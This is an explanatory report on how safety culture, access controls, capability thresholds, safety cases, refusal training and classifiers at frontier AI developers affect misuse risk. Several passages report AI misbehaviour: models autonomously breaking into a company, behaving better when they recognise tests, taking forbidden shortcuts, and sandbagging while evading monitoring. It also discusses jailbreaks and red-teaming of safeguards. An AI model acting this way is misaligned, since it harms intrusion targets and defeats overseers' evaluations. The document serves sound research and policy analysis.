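# Safety Culture and Access Controls at Frontier AI Developers: How They Affect the Risk of Misuse

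## What misuse risk is and which parts of it a developer controls

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models and sell access to the public, businesses and governments. Much of what makes a model useful to a biologist or a network engineer also makes it useful to someone who wants to start an epidemic or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore check users' identities, filter out dangerous answers, limit who may use the strongest versions, and monitor accounts. Whether these controls work depends partly on engineering and partly on the developer's safety culture, meaning the shared habits, incentives and lines of authority that determine how much weight safety gets against speed and revenue.

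Misuse occurs when a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Harm that a model causes against its user's intent is a different problem. The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's models autonomously broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. This was not misuse, but it would have been if a criminal had requested the break-in.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from having the model rather than other tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack, relative to public tools alone. A model that provides a dangerous fact therefore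 gives no uplift if an attacker could find the same fact with a search engine in a minute.

### Using a model without possessing it

People reach frontier models through an app, through an API, or by downloading the weights. An app is the developer's own website or phone program. The developer's servers run the model, and the developer can see the whole exchange. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the same kind of server. The developer still runs the model, but the customer may be a business with thousands of users whose names the developer may never learn. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A person with the weights and enough hardware can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

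Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the idea that a developer can let people use a model without giving them a copy. OpenAI was already doing this with GPT-3, a 2020 language model that approved users could reach only through a web interface and an API. Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file.

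Until then, researchers worried about misuse had mostly debated which information to publish. Shevlane thought that withholding information was a poor way to control technology with both good and bad uses, because no level of detail enables only the good ones. For instance, Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the code needed to generate text. Users couldn't use the model at all unless they found substitute code online, which gave them unrestricted use. A developer also can't take back information it has published, but it can withdraw a dangerous capability from a service it runs.

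Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, either through the software itself or through procedures such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls, so structured access also includes security against theft. A common objection is that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replied that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or that governments could regulate developers.

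### One attempt from start to finish

Suppose a man with a grievance, a couple of college biology courses and a few thousand dollars decides to make many people ill. He has that intent before he opens any app, and a developer can do little to change it, except that he may give up the idea if he expects to be caught.

Next, he needs access. The developer can ask who he is (a know-your-customer, or KYC, check) and can reserve its most capable or least restricted model for vetted users (trusted access). If an open-weight model is good enough for his purpose, he can avoid these controls, and that model's developer has no further chance to stop him.

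*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a well-defended developer would have against a malicious user with an account. A classifier, a separate model that scores text for danger, checks each request before the main model sees it. The main model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and another classifier checks its answer before the user sees it. If the user keeps asking, the developer suspends the account, then bans it, and in a bad enough case a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks make it hard to return under a new name. The user can still reword the question, break it into innocent-looking pieces, or look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards.

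An attacker who gets his answer must still obtain materials, set up somewhere to work, carry out procedures he has never done before, and find out why they failed. The developer sees none of this directly, but it does see his follow-up questions. An attacker who needs help over several weeks therefore gives the developer many more chances to notice him than one who needs a single answer. Other parties matter more at this stage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) identifies DNA synthesis, the step that turns a sequence on a screen into a physical molecule, as a critical point of control. The companies that make DNA to order control that step.

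The last link is harm, and its extent depends partly on how quickly the public-health system responds. RAND (2026), a policy research institute, proposes nine interventions along this chain. Three would restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and another would monitor the use of models in real time. Suppliers, health agencies and governments would be responsible for most of the others.

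The chain differs for other attackers. Chan and colleagues expect organized groups to turn information into action more readily than a lone attacker does, because they pool skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass verification and monitoring altogether. States may gain less in relative terms because they already have strong programmes, but a modest improvement could still matter a great deal.

### A working formula

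The chain can be written as a product:

expected extra successful attacks per year = number of attempters × probability of usable access × probability of getting past safeguards undetected × uplift in the chance of success

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack each year. Half of them get usable access to a capable model, and one in five of those gets past the safeguards undetected. If the model raises the chance of success for each of the remaining 100 people by one percentage point, it adds 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 1 successful attack a year on average. This excludes attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

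| Factor | Invented value | Halved | Extra attacks a year | What might halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempters | 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | Deterrence, policing; the developer only indirectly |
| Usable access | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Identity checks, restricted release, security against theft |
| Getting past safeguards undetected | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Refusals, classifiers, account monitoring |
| Uplift | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | Removing dangerous knowledge from the model; screening of materials by others |

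Halving any one factor halves the total, so a developer has reason to start with whichever is easiest to halve. Halving all four cuts the total to a sixteenth, which is why layered defences can work without any single layer being very good.

This calculation is accurate only if the factors are independent, and they are not. A ban that leads to a police report lowers the chance of getting past the safeguards, and it may also lower the number of people who try. More seriously, the people who get past safeguards are not a random sample of those who try. For example, 100 of the 1,000 attempters might be competent, with a 65% chance of getting past the safeguards and an uplift of 5.5 percentage points, while the other 900 have a 15% chance and an uplift of half a point. The averages would still be 0.2 and 0.01, but the expected number of extra attacks would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the competent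 100 would account for most of them. Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the risk, if the people best able to defeat safeguards are experts who gain little from the model. Chan and colleagues think that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

Clymer and colleagues built a fuller model along the same lines, and they treat safeguards as a cost in time instead of a gate that either opens or stays shut. Write a for the expected number of attempts a year, D for the expected damage of a successful one, f(t) for the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) for the probability of success after time t. Risk is then

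R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift from a deployed model is R with the safeguarded model available, minus R with no model at all. Safeguards act by stretching p(t). If an attacker needs 100 answers and could get ten a day from an unguarded model, he reaches a given chance of success after ten days. If evading the safeguards costs him another twenty days, he reaches the same chance only after thirty, and anyone who would have given up after two weeks never gets there. (These figures too are invented.) The authors concede that some of their assumptions are false, among them that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that time is the only thing the model changes. They argue that a developer can choose the inputs so as to err on the side of caution.

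### When attackers can choose among models

The formula so far covers only one model. When several developers offer equally capable models, most of the risk depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards at a strict developer and a 60% chance at a lax one. If all 1,000 attempters know this and go to the lax developer, the expected number of extra attacks is three. Cutting the strict developer's figure from 20% to 2% would not change that total, but halving the lax developer's figure would reduce it to 1.5.

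The argument is weaker when its assumptions don't fully hold. If attackers split evenly between the two developers, the strict developer's improvement lowers the total from two to about 1.55. Attackers may not know which provider is laxest, or may use the app they already have. And when one developer's model is well ahead of the others, attackers have no lax substitute until a rival catches up, so that developer's own controls matter most during its lead.

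Some evidence suggests that real attackers do not rely on a single AI supplier. The Irish Times describes University of Cambridge research, published in July 2026, which found that Boko Haram militants used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for propaganda, combat operations and weapons engineering. Their use of several tools does not by itself show that they switched when one refused. Governments face a similar problem. RAND finds that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

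A model's measured uplift also depends on which competing model it is compared with. Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection had novices plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had already been released. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and gave no statistically significant result. Kimi K3 is a fair baseline for measuring the effect of one more release. But if every developer compares its model with the most permissive one already available, each release can add little while the total uplift, compared with having only search engines, keeps growing.

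### What is known about uplift

The last factor in the formula is the hardest to measure, and researchers have made the most effort to measure it in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a beginner could use that kind of help to carry out laboratory work.

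Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to have access to the internet only and 77 to also have access to the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used an LLM.

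The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed them (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is consistent with either a large benefit or a large handicap. Two more finishers in the LLM group would have reversed the order. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

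That is a ratio, but the formula uses a difference. Suppose an unaided attacker had a 1% chance of success (another invented figure) and the ratio for one laboratory task applied to a whole attack, which is a large assumption. Uplift would then be 0.42 percentage points, with an interval running from a loss of 0.26 points to a gain of 1.62.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, despite its size. It also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one project. The classifiers were off, so the result is evidence about uplift but not about how well a developer's safeguards work. Most importantly, the trial tested mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training in using them,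 and Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reanalyzes the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task and gives a reason to expect later models to help novices more. In the original coding, 56 people in the LLM group requested the right DNA fragments and 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%. Some of the failures therefore began with bad advice, and the reanalysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Even so, 17 people used the right fragments and method and still failed.

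Researchers disagree about how reassuring that is. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for the same biosecurity group, SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a weak defence. Nobody appears to have published a finished wet-lab trial with 2026 models that could settle the matter. Reflection says its own trial is at an early stage.

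Studies that use written plans or computer-based tasks find larger effects in some cases and none in others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Of the participants, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write attack plans, which specialists then graded without knowing who had used a model. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revisions of existing plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The developer, Amazon, then added safeguards and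 retested the model, which no longer crossed the thresholds. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about feasibility. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, which still seems right.

The evidence of strong capability is firmer for cyberattacks, partly because a test can end in a real break-in to a practice system, without any laboratory work. The intrusion at Hugging Face went beyond practice systems and reached a real company, and Anthropic has reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model to do much of the work. How much a weak attacker gains is a separate question. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomized trial of this, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial had 157 participants of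 varying skill, half of them with AI tools, work on network operations and on finding and exploiting software flaws. Cyberattacks are also easier to repeat. An intruder who fails can try again the same evening, against the same target or another, so even a small uplift per attempt can add up to many more successful attacks.

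## How developers decide that a capability must be restricted

A developer has to decide how tightly to restrict a new model before anyone knows how much it would help a real attacker. Most leading developers decide this under a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed at the end of 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stated safeguards.

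The developer first works out how someone could use a model to cause severe harm, then tests whether the new model has the abilities this would take. It compares the results with its thresholds. If the model has crossed one, the developer chooses safeguards, argues that they reduce the risk enough, and asks whoever has authority over releases for approval. These steps can overlap. For example, early test results led OpenAI to tighten its safeguards while it was still developing GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

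### From a threat model to a threshold

A threat model describes a plausible route from a model's abilities to severe harm. Meta, for example, has published scenarios in which a small group of moderately skilled people carries out complex laboratory work, or in which a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. Developers use such scenarios to decide which abilities to test. METR found that the most common scenarios concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

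OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. An unreleased model can still do harm if a thief or an employee misuses it, or if it acts on its own.

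| Threshold | Ability that crosses it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Gives a novice with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis process without human help when connected to equipment |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws |
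| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Gives significant help with known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Gives significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons |
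| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

For biology, OpenAI defines its High level by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. These fixed baselines avoid the problem, described earlier, of comparing each release with the last. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

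Anthropic's two thresholds come from a policy that took effect in February 2026. The previous version distinguished between help for people with an undergraduate science degree and help for moderately resourced state programmes. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both statements can be true if the help falls short of what a novel weapon would require, and experts have to judge where that line falls.

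### What a test result can support

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has models attack them. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and, in later testing, in 6 of 10. No publicly released model had completed the simulation before April, according to a Romanian news report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

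With only ten attempts, the improvement could be much smaller or larger than it looks. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 3 successes out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with about 26% to 88%. Even the lower result is serious for a decision about access, because an attacker with a 30% chance each time would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. However, a real defender might notice the failures, and AISI had planted a route to the goal.

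Completing a planted route shows that a model can complete a long attack. It is weaker evidence that the model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, which requires finding unknown flaws or devising new strategies against well-defended targets. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a harder network, Zero Energy, whose designers deliberately left no way in. The models had to obtain a reusable credential for an administrator's account, and AISI gave them this objective without hints. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

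A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they started without login credentials. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. The result shows what the models can do for someone who already has some access to a network and has got past the safeguards. Developers assess much the same thing when they apply a capability threshold, because they use it to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

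### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

AISI published the Zero Energy results in December 2026, three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had less evidence when it classified the model. It had faced the same difficulty in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, the lower level. Two months before that, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was assuming its new models could pose a high risk (Coulton, 2025).

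In August, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security for work on the model by isolating test environments, restricting network access and strengthening protection of the weights. It also paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

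OpenAI then gathered further evidence, which it reported on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

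Experts also had Astra try to attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, seven months after it first applied the High classification.

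That evidence is strong for the software the experts tested, but OpenAI's definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems without giving a number. OpenAI applied the stricter level. A developer that wanted to avoid that level could have used the same wording to argue that two targets were too few.

Precautionary classification is a reasonable response to such doubts, because a developer can act without first proving that a model is dangerous. However, the added safeguards can hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some harmless work, including work by people defending computer systems. The approach also works only if there is a higher risk level that a model might reach. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so its framework lists no further cybersecurity ability that would require stronger protection. Under the European Union's code of practice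 for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, companies should define at least one risk level that a model has not yet reached.

### Showing that the safeguards are enough

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that the model's safeguards reduce the risk enough. One way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In a misuse safety case, the central claim might be that releasing the model with its safeguards adds less than a stated amount of expected harm.

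In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to attack its safeguards as a criminal would. The team tries to get answers to a representative set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how much time and effort this takes. Those measurements go into the uplift model described earlier, and experts estimate the other inputs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the red team needs eight hours to get each answer from the model, including the time it loses when the developer bans its accounts, and that an attack requires 30 answers. An attacker would then need 240 hours. If 100 people try each year, 5% of them are willing to spend that long, and the answers raise their chance of success by two percentage points, the model adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 successful attacks a year. A developer whose limit was 0.2 attacks a year could claim to be under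 it.

Now suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most harmful requests in a field. The time needed falls to half an hour per answer, or 15 hours in all, and 60% of the attackers are willing to spend that long. The model would then add attacks at a rate of 1.2 a year. If the developer blocks the method after a month, that month adds 0.1 attacks, about as many as a whole normal year. The argument therefore depends on how fast the developer finds and fixes new jailbreaks as well as on the tests before release, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep updating its estimate while the model is in use.

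Some of the inputs are guesses, such as the share of attackers who would persist for 240 hours. No red team can measure that share, and the estimate quadruples if it is 20% instead of 5%. The hired attackers may also be less skilled or less patient than the best real ones. A safety case at least makes these assumptions visible, so an outsider can dispute a particular number.

AISI recommends a similar order in its *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025). The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and how they will do it. It then gathers evidence on whether they work, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A developer that sets the requirement before seeing the results will find it harder to lower afterwards.

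OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to jailbreak it into giving cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate does not show how long an attacker would need to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so the true effort could be far greater.

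OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that comes closer to measuring the effort an attacker needs. Automated attackers get a fixed number of attempts and can adapt to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it never gives harmful help. A safety case could use that result once someone had estimated how long an attempt takes a person.

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the framework a weak commitment because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be. The objection still applies to OpenAI's wording for Astra.

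### Who approves the release

According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can depart from the group's advice, as the newsletter AiNews reported when the framework's current version came out. The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision.

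Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the final say to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying it out. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and weakened its pledge to pause development. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review the case for a release, and the framework names no single person who decides.

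None of these frameworks gives anyone outside the company the power to block a release. The people inside the company who can overrule a safety recommendation are usually also responsible for its revenue.

### How much the frameworks commit developers to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it addressed in an exemplary way. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less than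 firm commitments.

Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most developers could improve a great deal by adopting one another's practices. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends on how the criteria are weighted. OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks, and without the governance criteria it would have led by about 33% to 29%.

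The frameworks give readers little basis for judging whether the promised safeguards would be enough, which is a more serious finding than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues expect a company to state how much risk it will accept, preferably as a probability and a severity of harm, and to explain why its safeguards keep the risk below that level. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A misuse safety case would supply the missing explanation, but it also needs a stated limit on risk.

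These scores measure documents, so a company could earn points for a threshold set too high to matter, or lose points for good practices it had not written down. SaferAI, which conducted the study, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Anthropic has since replaced the policy that the researchers scored.

Numerical thresholds would leave less room for interpretation, but a company can abandon them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from its final framework in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the cyber thresholds in the draft framework.

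### Tests that models outgrow or recognize

A capability threshold is useful only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it, and models are quickly outgrowing those tests. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. A perfect score can show that a model has crossed one threshold, but not that it remains below the next. To show that, a developer needs a difficult test that the model fails and needs to know that the failure is genuine.

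Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, as OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 in *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), each generation is better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent responses from simulated tools and contrived obstacles. Tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

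The best evidence comes from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study published by OpenAI that compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use cases.

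A model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones.

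*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which one added sentence made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 look much better behaved. The sentence stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The sentence hinted at what the test measured, which may explain why it had an effect when a bare statement in the OpenAI study did not. The work is very tentative, according to peralice.

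These studies measured how models behave, but capability thresholds depend on what models can do. In capability tests, the danger is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra held back in its capability tests, and its cyber results crossed the top threshold anyway. Sandbagging matters more when a model scores below a threshold, because the developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak.

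OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels of biological capability, and OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because it might have deliberately underperformed on the tests. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did.

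## Refusals and classifiers: how a model is made to withhold dangerous help

Developers use several layers of safeguards to make a model withhold dangerous help. They can leave hazardous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, and run classifiers that check requests, answers and the model's internal activity.

The man with a grievance from the earlier example asks how to produce a dangerous virus. A university virologist asks why her experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The developer wants to stop him and help her, which is difficult because detailed answers to both might cover some of the same laboratory work.

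### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can search its training data for dangerous material, such as documents about making pathogens more harmful, and remove it before training begins. If this works, a user who asks for this information gets a vague or wrong answer even when every later safeguard fails, because the model never learned the details. This protection doesn't depend on judging the user's intentions, but virologists also get worse help if the developer removes too much.

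*Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this kind of filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models, whose users can strip out trained refusals. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences instead of ordinary text, but that it would not necessarily survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). Both findings may be right, since they concern different kinds of model.

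This weakness matters less when people can use the model only through the developer's app, because they cannot retrain it. But a model that can search the web may find some of what the developer removed from its training data. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because most users never need to know how to enhance a pathogen, but a model needs to know how software fails in order to program well.

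### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training starts with example requests paired with the responses the developer wants. The developer first adjusts the model's weights to make those responses more likely (supervised fine-tuning), then has the model answer new requests and rewards the answers that follow its safety policy (reinforcement learning). Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* describes both steps. The examples must also include harmless requests, because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse everything.

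After this training, the model should decline the man's request and help the virologist, perhaps leaving out details that its policy restricts. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter boundary that it can switch on for users it has flagged as high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The model learns to refuse from a limited set of examples, and a jailbreak is a request that falls outside what it learned. OpenAI therefore uses automated attackers to search for jailbreaks, then trains the model on the ones they find. The following figures from OpenAI show the share of jailbreak prompts that each model refused without classifiers. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models from the same family as Astra.

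| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored low partly because OpenAI's test used attackers instructed to break GPT models and prompts meant to defeat earlier models. Astra's improvement is more informative because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so Astra could not have succeeded just by memorizing known attacks.

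The cheaper models refuse dangerous requests less reliably. Luna failed to refuse 27% of the severe biology prompts, compared with about 2% for Astra. Luna is also less capable, so its failures may be less useful to an attacker. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### Classifiers that check the conversation

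A developer can add protection without changing the main model by using separate classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's researchers published an influential version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2025). They wrote a constitution, a description of the kinds of content to block and allow, and used it to generate training examples. They also trained the classifiers on large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

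The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway through. The input classifier, which reads the request first, would probably stop the man. The virologist might get past the input classifier but have her answer cut off if the details she needed resembled the ones he wanted.

Red teams attacked this system for thousands of hours, and it showed promising resistance to universal jailbreaks. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to the compute needed, which limited its practical use. At that refusal rate, a hypothetical service with ten million requests a day would refuse 38,000 of them, nearly all harmless.

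### A cheap probe before a costly check

Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, rebuilt the system in stages. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This version cost 50% more to run. To save money, they had a smaller classifier check everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. In the final version, a probe does the initial check.

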